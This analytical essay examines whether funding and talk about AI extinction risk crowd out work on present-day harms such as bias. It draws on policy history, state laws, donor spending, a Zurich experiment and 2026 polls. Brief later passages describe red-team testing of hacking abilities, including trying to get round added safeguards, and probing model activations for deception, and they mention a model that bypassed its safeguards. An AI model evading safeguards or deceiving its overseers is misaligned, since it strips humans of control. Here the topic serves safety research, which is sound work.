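Buchanan helped to design the limits on selling advanced chips to China. Some people saw a conflict of interest, because Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in early 2021 and Anthropic urged the Trump administration in 2025 to keep the limits. The timing weakens that argument, since Anthropic had not yet released a product when the first limits came out in October 2022. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic shares, by then worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

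Horizon fellows have also worked on chip limits, one for the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American buyers priority for the best chips. His office didn't answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with it. Donor-funded advisers have probably mattered most on chip limits, but the policy also appeals to people who worry about China's army and never think about extinction. This work took little away from AI ethics, since the officials who police chip sales would not otherwise be investigating biased hiring software.

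### An executive order and a summit

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, about two weeks after Politico's report. Matheny had left the White House to run the RAND Corporation, a large research institute. According to the Examiner, he told an internal meeting in October that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week". If donors had captured AI policy, there should be evidence of it in the order.

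In his order, Biden required companies to tell the government about their largest training runs and share the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10²⁶ calculations, more than any known model had used at the time. He also ordered work on screening purchases of synthetic DNA, which someone could use to make a biological weapon. But most of the order was about other subjects. Biden told agencies to address discrimination by software that screens tenants or decides on benefits, protect consumers from fraud, support research on privacy and study the effects of AI on jobs.

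The provisions on advanced models were tougher in one respect, because they bound private companies. In much of the material on discrimination and jobs, Biden asked agencies for guidance or reports, or encouraged them to use powers they already had. The difference could reflect the advisers' priorities, but it could also reflect the limits of presidential power, since Biden based the reporting rule on a 1950 defence law that would have been little use against unfair lending. In March 2024 the White House budget office did tell agencies to check their own AI systems for discrimination or stop using them. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, which also ended the reporting rule.

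The British government's AI Safety Summit, which opened at Bletchley Park two days after Biden signed, gives the critics a stronger example. Of the four round tables on the risks of advanced AI, one was about misuse, such as biological attacks and hacking, one about unexpected jumps in ability, and one about loss of control. The fourth had to cover elections, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality. In an open letter, more than 100 organisations and experts, including the Trades Union Congress, called the summit a missed opportunity and objected that it had marginalised the people AI most affects.

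Those people did lose time on the agenda at Bletchley, because a two-day meeting has only so many sessions. But the summit also gave their supporters an audience. In London on the opening day, Vice President Kamala Harris described a pensioner who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, and asked whether that was not existential for him. The same day, ten foundations announced their $200 million for AI in the public interest.

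Matsakis noted that Politico had traced the influence of effective altruists on AI policy in Britain as well as the United States, so donors may have had some part in the agenda of the Bletchley summit. The summit produced a declaration and a British testing institute, but no law. The organisers of the later summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi chose wider themes.

### Laws by the harm they address

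Laws are harder to reverse than executive orders, and by December 2026 legislators had passed enough laws to compare. In November 2026 The Paypers, a trade publication, described the three state laws on frontier (most advanced) models, and in December Transformer reported on the federal proposals.

| Law or proposal | Main harm | Main requirement | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
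| California SB 53 | Catastrophe from frontier models | Published safety plans, incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophe from frontier models | Published safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophe from frontier models | Similar duties, with yearly outside audits from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
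| EU AI Act, largest general-purpose models | Large-scale risks, including loss of control | Testing and reduction of risks | Began to apply in August 2025 |
| US FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | Dangerous frontier models | A federal regulator, with power to block models | Not law |
| US Take It Down Act | Intimate images shared without consent, including deepfakes | Platforms must remove them within 48 hours | Signed in May 2025; removal duty began in May 2026 |
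| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots that harm users, especially children | Disclosure that the chatbot is AI, steps to prevent suicide | In force since January 2026 |
| Illinois HB 3773 | Discrimination at work | Ban on AI that discriminates in hiring, promotion or dismissal | In force since January 2026 |
| EU ban on "nudification" apps | Fake nude images and child sexual abuse material | Ban on such systems | Began to apply on 2 December 2026 |
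| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Unfair decisions about jobs, credit and services | Data checks, record-keeping and human oversight | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

These laws are only a selection, so the number on each side means little. But the same legislatures have often acted on both existential risk and present harms. California's governor signed SB 53 and the chatbot law within about two weeks of each other in autumn 2025. Illinois passed its law on discrimination at work in 2024 and its frontier law in 2026. Congress has acted against intimate deepfakes while the three frontier proposals are still pending, which is the opposite of what we would expect if donor-funded advisers had hijacked policy.

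The charge looks more plausible for bias than for present-day harms as a whole. AI ethicists have studied bias in employers' and banks' software for longer than almost anything else, yet in the United States they have won fewer protections against it than campaigners have won against deepfakes. Opposition from business could explain this even without any attention to extinction risk. Employers and banks defend software that saves them money, and the evidence of discrimination is usually statistical, whereas hardly anyone publicly defends fake nude pictures or a chatbot that encourages a child's suicide.

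The frontier laws don't address bias either. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A hiring tool that rejects thousands of qualified applicants wouldn't meet that definition.

### Who delayed Europe's rules on hiring and credit?

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Its core was a set of rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, scores people for credit or decides who gets public benefits. Suppliers of these systems were due to comply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 extended the deadline to December 2027, and to August 2028 for makers of products that contain high-risk AI, such as medical devices (The National Law Review, July 2026).

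The duties for the largest general-purpose models had already taken effect in August 2025, so Europe introduced its rules on loss of control on time but postponed those on biased decisions. This is the best available example of displacement in legislation.

The campaign for the delay suggests a different cause. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause that would also cover general-purpose models. Sweden's prime minister and CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Apple, Google and Meta, had also asked for a pause. The Commission said that the technical standards companies needed for compliance were late. More than 100 campaign groups opposed its plan.

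None of the arguments for delay depended on extinction risk. The rules on large models probably escaped delay because they took effect only a month after the companies' letter, whereas lobbyists had another year to push for a delay to the high-risk rules.

### The accusation moves to the right

In 2024 Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican, wrote to federal agencies that AI fellows might be shaping policy "to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people". He claimed that large AI companies were using these fellows to advance an anti-competitive agenda. Meredith Whittaker had said something similar a year earlier about Altman's proposal for a new regulator. But Cruz was also hostile to AI ethics. In October 2024 he released the report that attacked thousands of National Science Foundation grants and used "biased" as one of its search terms.

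David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, went further in November 2025, blaming Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that rich effective altruists had paid for, as Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. He relied on a calculation by the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt that a few donors had put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. By January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he was warning that America could lose the AI race because of pessimism.

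Weiss-Blatt's total is believable, because Open Philanthropy's $330 million up to October 2023 and its commitments for 2024 and 2025 alone come to about $850 million. But much of that paid for laboratories, courses and computing power, so Sacks's description of it as "propaganda money" is misleading. His comparison of Chinese and American attitudes doesn't show that grants caused the gap, which could have many causes. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and also wanted AI's benefits.

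In 2026 the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, attacked the same donors, citing much larger sums. Its report *The $43 Billion Machine* claims that effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic have spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. In the press release *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, Buzzetti described the money already spent as support for "Democrats and left-wing causes".

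Grants from Coefficient Giving make up $3.9 billion of the $5.9 billion. That must include grants for other causes, such as global health and farm animals, because its AI safety funding up to the end of 2025 was only a little over a fifth as much. The $37.8 billion is the value of the Anthropic founders' pledges at the company's February share price.

The group also gives two versions of its most striking statistic. In its summary, it says that 99.8 per cent of the whole network's $611 million in political donations went to Democrats. In its press release, it applies the same percentage to donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees. Neither version fits easily with Horizon's placements, since Horizon has placed more fellows with Republicans than with Democrats and sent others to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

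Buzzetti's group doesn't want the money to go to AI ethics instead. Its list of megadonors includes Reid Hoffman, who helped set up the $27 million fund for AI ethics in 2017. Like Sacks, the group wants to stop states from regulating AI.

### What the industry spends

According to Lazzaro, federal lobbying in 2022 cost five big technology companies (Microsoft, Meta, Google, Apple and Amazon) almost $69 million between them. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent organisation, about one twenty-sixth as much. CSET's $97 million over three years comes to about $32 million a year, less than half the companies' total. These ratios are only a guide to scale, because the companies lobbied on many subjects besides AI and a think tank's research is different from lobbying.

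Industry donors also support think tanks. The Searchlight Institute, which urges Democrats to regulate AI lightly, had not disclosed its board. Jacobin's *The “Moderate” Think Tank Pushing Dems to Loosen AI Rules* (2026) revealed that one member was a major Democratic donor with a stake in the chip designer Nvidia.

Much more money went into the 2026 elections. Super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't give to candidates directly, spent $79 million supporting AI or opposing its critics across 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). That total includes groups on both sides of the regulation debate. Leading the Future, the largest network, wants light rules and a national law that overrides state ones. Its major donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave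 $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stronger safeguards.

Their main fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) described the industry's aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers behind them. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) put the combined figure slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42 per cent of the two networks' spending on primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

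In 2023 critics argued that warnings of extinction served AI companies. Three years later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and two of the industry's leading investors, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, were paying to defeat a candidate who had helped write a law to prevent AI catastrophes. They evidently saw such rules as a threat. Anthropic's support for Public First fits the critics' theory better, since a rich company can afford safety rules that might burden its smaller rivals. Depending on its wording, the national law that Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz want could also endanger state protections against bias, so AI ethicists and AI safety campaigners have the same reason to oppose it.

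Leading the Future's spending has achieved little so far. By late October only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, which Sledge attributed partly to public anger about data centres and jobs. In South Carolina's Senate race, two groups linked to the network spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Altman had already concluded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

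## Does talk of extinction lower concern about present-day harms?

Talk of extinction probably doesn't lower concern about present-day harms, at least among the general public. In the best experiment on the question, people who read headlines about extinction were about as worried about bias, misinformation and job loss as people who read no headlines. When a warning about extinction reached a very large audience in September 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives barely changed. However, one of the experiment's results supports the critics, and none of this evidence covers the legislators, editors and donors who decide where resources go.

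### Five headlines and a questionnaire

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim that talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered all three experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance so that they couldn't choose the most favorable result afterwards.

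Each experiment had four groups. Three of them each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group's headlines presented AI as a possible catastrophe for humanity, another's described harms AI does now, and the third's described its benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that any difference in the answers would come from the subject, not the writing.

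Everyone then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In February, Hoes and Gilardi asked about capability, meaning how likely people thought AI was to cause each problem or to be capable of causing it. They then realised that people might be confusing how probable a problem was with how bad it would be, so in May they asked separately about the likelihood of each outcome within ten years and its impact if it happened. In June they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

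The June participants thought AI was much more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and much more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of both about equally, which is odd if one of them is human extinction. Some may have been thinking of milder catastrophes, or not taking the question literally.

The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large by chance if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upwards because they were testing 69 hypotheses, of which three or four would fall below 0.05 by chance.

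| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
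| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

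The headlines raised the rating for existential harm by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, so participants were evidently paying attention. In February the same headlines also made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm, the opposite of what distraction would do. This resembles the wider-alarm case, in which fear of one danger draws attention to others. The June result points the same way but is too weak to rely on.

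### The fall in May

The critics' best evidence is the May result for impact. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a little under 5 per cent of the scale's range. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 just misses the conventional cut-off of 0.05, but a value of 0.049 would have been hardly any stronger evidence.

It is also the result a critic would have predicted. A faulty credit score may look trivial to someone who has just read about the end of humanity, even if that person still thinks faulty credit scores are common. The May ratings fit this reading loosely, since likelihood went up while impact went down, although the rise could easily be due to chance. The February capability question could have hidden such a pattern, because it combined likelihood and impact.

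But the fall didn't recur in June, when the impact rating rose by a statistically insignificant 0.11. The p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 either way, so the true effect in June was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4. June was the better test because it had more participants and each rated every statement, whereas in May each person rated only one statement of each kind.

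There are still two reasons not to dismiss the May result completely. Half of the people in May were British, but the June experiment had only Americans, so it could not have detected an effect specific to Britain. The simple average of the two results is also still a fall, though a very small one of roughly 0.15 points.

Hoes and Gilardi chose a firmer title than their results justify, but in the text they accurately write that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. Hoes was also careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

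### Ratings and front pages

The participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, whereas the critics were complaining about months of coverage, podcasts and Senate hearings. Repetition might build up an effect that five headlines can't produce, or people might get bored and stop reacting, and the experiment can't show which. The participants also came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples by gender and political views, but paid participants may differ from the public in other ways.

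Using ChatGPT to rewrite the headlines in the style of the New York Times made the comparison fairer, but it may have removed some of the drama that critics think is harmful. Whittaker had objected to an "adrenalizing ghost story", and the rewritten headlines were probably calmer than the ones she had in mind.

A more basic limit is that people can rate extinction and bias nine out of ten each, but an editor with one space on the front page has to choose between them. If a story about extinction replaces one about a biased hiring tool, readers miss what they would have learned about the tool. The control group read no headlines, so comparing it with the extinction group can't measure that loss. In the first two experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank risks and to say whether they would support a petition for responsible AI. These questions come closer to a real choice, but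 their article concentrates on the ratings.

They also did not study anyone with power over the agenda. An experiment could give newspaper editors or legislators' aides a limited number of stories or briefings to choose from, and vary whether an extinction warning was in the news. That would test the claim the critics made much more directly.

### What people searched for in 2023

Before the Zurich experiments, the most careful attempt to check the claim used Google search data. In December 2023, an AI governance researcher, who admitted to being closer to AI safety than to AI ethics, complained that people on both sides kept asserting an answer without looking for evidence. The researcher compared searches made between ChatGPT's release and the extinction warnings of spring 2023 with searches made after the warnings.

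Searches for most terms connected with AI ethics increased. Searches for "AI ethics" rose by 1.0 standard deviations (a unit based on how much a series normally varies), "algorithmic bias" by 0.5, the AI Now Institute by 0.9 and copyright by 1.3. Searches for autonomous weapons fell by 0.5, and those for the Alan Turing Institute and Emily Bender fell slightly.

These changes alone don't show much, because ChatGPT had made people curious about everything to do with AI. The researcher therefore assumed a simple causal model in which general interest in AI drives searches about both extinction and a present-day harm, and searches about extinction may then affect searches about the harm. Under this model, any connection between the two that remains after accounting for general interest should be the effect of extinction talk.

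The model showed no clear effect for ten of the 14 terms. When searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation, searches for Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 and searches for Bender by 0.4, while searches for copyright fell by 0.3. The researcher named only copyright as a possible exception to the finding of no harm, but searches for "AI ethics" also fell, by 0.1, with a margin of error that just excludes zero.

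Copyright had the largest overall increase of any term. If the model is right, extinction talk held back a subject that was still growing quickly. But people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI, such as putting music in a video, so the researcher gave the figure little weight.

The model's weak point is its assumption that nothing else affects both kinds of search. Altman's appearance before the Senate in May 2023, for example, could have led people to search for extinction, regulation and several of the critics in the same week. The hearing's effect would then appear in the model as an effect of extinction talk. The researcher acknowledged that such hidden causes probably existed and called the evidence weak.

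Counts of Twitter followers showed a similar pattern. Prominent AI ethicists seemed to gain followers faster during and after the spring of 2023, with sudden jumps for Whittaker, Bender and Arvind Narayanan. Journalists quoted these three, among others, against the extinction warnings, so the dispute may have given them a larger audience. It is less clear that the new followers were interested in their views on hiring software or benefits systems.

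The researcher also looked at foundation grants, new policies such as Biden's executive order, and environmentalism, and thought that together they gave some reason to doubt that talk of extinction lowers concern about present-day harms. That seems a fair reading of the evidence available in 2023, though it covered only about half a year after the warnings.

### Which warnings make people act?

By late 2025, some people who wanted stronger rules on AI had concluded that talk of extinction wasn't working. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

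Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four of the messages each time. People therefore had to make trade-offs, which the Zurich ratings didn't require. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. People aged 18 to 24 were a little more receptive and placed it fourth.

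The result is good news for only some present-day harms. Inequality, the theme closest to what AI ethicists have studied longest, was among the three that people more often picked as least persuasive. None of the six themes was specifically about discrimination. AI ethicists may therefore struggle to interest the public in biased software whether or not anyone talks about extinction.

Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners who want public pressure to produce rules that reduce AI's risks, including existential ones. They recommend talking about jobs and children because those subjects are more likely to get people involved. If others in AI safety follow this advice, they will spend money publicising harms that AI does now. AI ethicists could reasonably worry about allies who treat those harms as a means to something else, but it is hard to say that such publicity distracts from the harms.

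The team also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" had stayed extremely low since 2023, despite the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides connected with chatbots. On this evidence, these few stories about teenagers raised more interest in regulation than nearly three years of warnings about extinction.

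They thought extinction warnings were failing because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike any they have experienced. These are permanent features of human psychology, so the explanation implied that the warnings would keep failing. Ten months later, one such warning became perhaps the most widely seen statement anyone had made about AI risk.

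### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He also wrote that this was not a marketing stunt.

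Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, publicly agreed with him. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10 per cent and said Anthropic still had no plan for controlling a superintelligent system. Two days after the resignation, Coxon's post had more than 150 million views (Forlini, 2026).

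Other researchers had said similar things to far smaller audiences. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared Coxon's post with two earlier ones. Jan Leike's, when he left OpenAI in May 2024, had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's, when he left Anthropic in February 2026, had about one million in two days. X counts a view when a post appears on a screen, and one person can account for several, so Coxon's 150 million views came from fewer than 150 million readers, though still far more than the earlier posts had.

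Lichtenberg thinks the difference was mostly due to the public mood. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, data centres were not yet a political issue. By September 2026, 64 per cent of Americans told pollsters that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent were worried about electricity prices. People who already resented AI companies for one reason may have been more willing to believe something worse about them.

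If that is right, present-day harms helped to spread the warning about extinction. People who make the hijacking charge assume influence in the other direction, and overlook the possibility that anger about electricity bills could make people listen to an alignment researcher. But this explanation relies on timing, and Lichtenberg offers another, an availability cascade, which needs no deeper cause. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use this term for a process in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it to others. A chance event can start a cascade, and the claim it spreads may be true or false.

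Politicians reacted within days. Ted Cruz, who had earlier attacked both donor-funded AI fellows and research on bias, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, who was working on legislation to pause AI development, arranged a briefing for senators. If the episode took senators' time away from present-day harms, it most plausibly did so through briefings like this, but nobody has yet compared what Congress did that autumn with what it would otherwise have done.

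### Before and after September

Pollsters had been asking Americans about AI for years, so we can see whether worry about everyday harm fell after Coxon's post. Before the post, it had been rising. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 70 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56 per cent in April 2025. In the same poll, 55 per cent thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than a year earlier, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

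Gallup (2026) asked a broader question and found that 39 per cent thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31 per cent in 2025 but roughly the same as in 2023. Among adults under 30, the figure was nearly half, Semafor reported in July.

Many people already thought extinction was likely before Coxon said so, but few of them acted as if they did. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. Of these voters, 27 per cent said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6 per cent of all those polled named AI as one of their two most important issues. A fear that hardly affects how people rank political issues can't be lowering the rank of many other issues.

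After the resignation, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The poll also repeated its question about daily life, and 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good, almost the same share as in March.

| Pollster | Question | 2023 | 2025 | March to July 2026 | September 2026 |
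|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | no figure | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will reduce the number of jobs | no figure | 56% | 70% | no figure |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% | 31% | 39% | no figure |

The 53 per cent figure is the closest thing to a real-world version of the Zurich experiment, because Americans answered the same question before and after much more extinction news than the experiment used. But there was no control group of Americans who missed the news, so the figure might have reached 60 per cent without it. The question is also too general to detect a loss of interest in one particular harm, such as bias.

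Three weeks after the most successful extinction warning so far, the pollsters also asked people to choose between two dangers. More were concerned about humans using AI to do harm (52 per cent) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33 per cent). The question doesn't cleanly separate existential risk from present-day harms, because human misuse can be catastrophic too. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in mid-September that most Americans feared AI models would act on their own to hurt people, while concern about jobs remained.

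In a Politico poll taken the week after the resignation, about half of Americans said that AI leaders who warn the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26 per cent agreed with the critics that the warnings are marketing, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). In the same poll, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

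Averages can hide changes within political groups. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent. Liberals are also the most likely to support laws against discrimination by software. If fear of extinction were replacing concern about bias, the shift should appear among them first, and a pollster could check by asking the same liberals about both every few months.

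Concern about nearer problems seems to have kept growing. In *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, a December report for the Pew Research Center, Park (2026) reported that more Americans were worried about AI moving too fast, and that young adults drove a rise in concern about the environment and education. AI ethicists have warned about the energy use of large models since at least 2020, so the public has moved towards their view on that subject during a year full of talk about extinction.

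### Voters don't make the grants

Public opinion can influence government spending because legislators have to win elections, but it has much less influence on philanthropy. Coefficient Giving doubled its commitments to AI safety in 2025, before Coxon's post and when few voters ranked AI among their main concerns. By March 2026, seven in ten Americans expected AI to cost jobs, but research on AI and work still received far less money than AI safety.

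The Zurich results are therefore compatible with any rate of displacement in money. Suppose extinction headlines had no effect on 10,799 of the participants but persuaded the remaining one, a billionaire, to move $50 million from AI ethics to AI safety. The average ratings would look almost the same, because one person has little effect on an average across thousands.

The reverse is also possible. The public could lose interest in biased software while Ford and MacArthur went on paying for research on it.

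The next large donors may include Coxon's former colleagues at Anthropic. They have spent years discussing the danger with people such as Hubinger, so a study of how five headlines affect strangers is a poor guide to how these donors will divide their money.

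## How much work serves both aims?

Some methods serve both AI safety and AI ethics, but most individual projects serve only one. About one in ten conference papers from the two fields uses the vocabulary of both. There is no similar count of grants. If a tenth of each side's money in 2026 paid for work that helped both, counting that money on both sides would cut the headline ratio of safety to ethics funding from ten to one to about five to one, or $1,010 million against $200 million. The shared work funded by AI safety would add as much to the AI ethics total as a year of funding from Humanity AI.

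### One kind of test, two dangers

An auditor can test an AI system without knowing how it works inside, by giving it tasks and comparing the results with a standard chosen in advance. The same method can reveal a biased hiring decision or a dangerous ability to break into computers.

| Step | Biased hiring decision | Dangerous hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| Define the problem | Equally qualified applicants get interviews at different rates because of race or gender | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step |
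| Build the tasks | Pairs of applications that differ only in details suggesting race or gender | Realistic copies of protected systems, with the tools an attacker would have |
| Run the model | Ask whether to interview each applicant | Let the model attack |
| Compare with the standard | Compare the two groups' interview rates | Check which systems it broke into, and how much help it needed |
| Fix and repeat | Change the model, then run the same applications again | Add safeguards, then try to get round them |

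The tasks have to be realistic. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that telling a model not to discriminate seemed to work in simple tests. The bias came back when the tests included a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Interview rates then differed between groups by up to 12 per cent. If that means percentage points, a model judging 500 pairs of applications would offer one group up to 60 more interviews than the other.

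Hacking tests can miss a problem for the same reason. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains why the company rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity in September 2026, and it defines that level much as the table does. A model reaches the level if it can do the damage "with the right tools and access", so a dangerous model could pass a test that withheld the tools. OpenAI had earlier thought Astra might be at that level, and ran more tests before deciding that it was.

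The two kinds of test need different evidence, though. A hacking test needs security experts and a network to attack, but one successful break-in is enough to prove that a model can do it. A bias auditor needs hundreds of comparable cases, because any one applicant may have been rejected for a good reason. A laboratory that has built one of these tests has therefore done little of the work for the other. Both fields would gain more from a law that gave independent testers access to companies' models.

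### Reading a model from the inside

Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a model to work out what it is computing. When a model processes a job application, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a concept such as gender may correspond to a direction. They often find this direction by feeding the model many texts that differ only in the gender of the person described, then subtracting one group's average activations from the other's.

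The hiring study found directions for race and gender using a simple artificial dataset, then neutralised them while the model was judging applicants. In its simplest form, the edit is

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *d*)*d* + *cd*

where *h* is the model's activations, *d* is the gender direction (with length 1), *h* · *d* is how far the activations lie along it, and *c* is a neutral value. If one applicant scores 3 along the direction and another scores −1, setting *c* to 1 gives both a score of 1. The model can then no longer use that direction to tell them apart. After the edit, the differences in interview rates were usually below 1 per cent and always below 2.5 per cent, and the models did their other work almost as well as before.

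A safety researcher could use the same method to look for a direction that separates honest answers from deceptive ones. This is harder because the researcher has to provoke or stage deception to get examples of it, while anyone can write a thousand applications with men's and women's names. A skill like hacking may also draw on many abilities, so there may be no single direction to find. Interpretability is still one of the best candidates for work that serves both aims, since a better method for finding directions could help with either problem.

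### What only one side needs

When a computer system wrongly refuses someone benefits, that person needs the decision reversed and the money paid. That takes caseworkers, lawyers and records of everyone affected. This work might make the agency more careful next time, but it would do almost nothing to keep a much more advanced system under human control.

Some safety research has equally little to do with present-day harms. Researchers study how people could check the work of a system more capable than they are, or design such a system to let them switch it off. None of this would have helped Paul Zilly, since journalists could use public records to test the software that scored him.

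Incident reporting could serve both fields, because one database can hold reports of both a wrongly stopped welfare benefit and a model that bypassed its safeguards. But the state laws in California and New York require developers of frontier models to report critical incidents. A welfare office using older, simpler software has no duty to report under either law.

Roytburg and Miller see common ground between accountability, which AI ethicists study, and "scalable oversight", the safety field's term for supervising AI whose work people can't easily check. Both involve human supervision of complex systems. But accountability also means deciding which company or official must answer for a harm, and supervising the AI better doesn't determine who that should be.

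### Does the harm come from AI misbehaving?

Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said that algorithmic racism and existential risk from AI both arise when AI systems don't behave as their programmers intended. If he was right, research on making AI do what people intend would reduce both, and much more work would serve both aims.

His account fits some biased decisions. A bank that wants to predict who will repay a loan gains nothing when its software turns down reliable customers because of their race. But the article that quoted him, reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News, also mentioned surveillance, autonomous weapons and models that scrape artists' work without payment. A company that collects paintings to train a model does so deliberately, and a government that uses AI to track its critics wants the system to work, so making AI more obedient could make these harms worse.

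Even COMPAS is a doubtful example of software misbehaving, because much of the dispute was about which kind of equality its makers should have aimed for. According to Roytburg and Miller, AI ethicists ask whose values and interests a system's objective represents, a question that comes before whether the system follows that objective.

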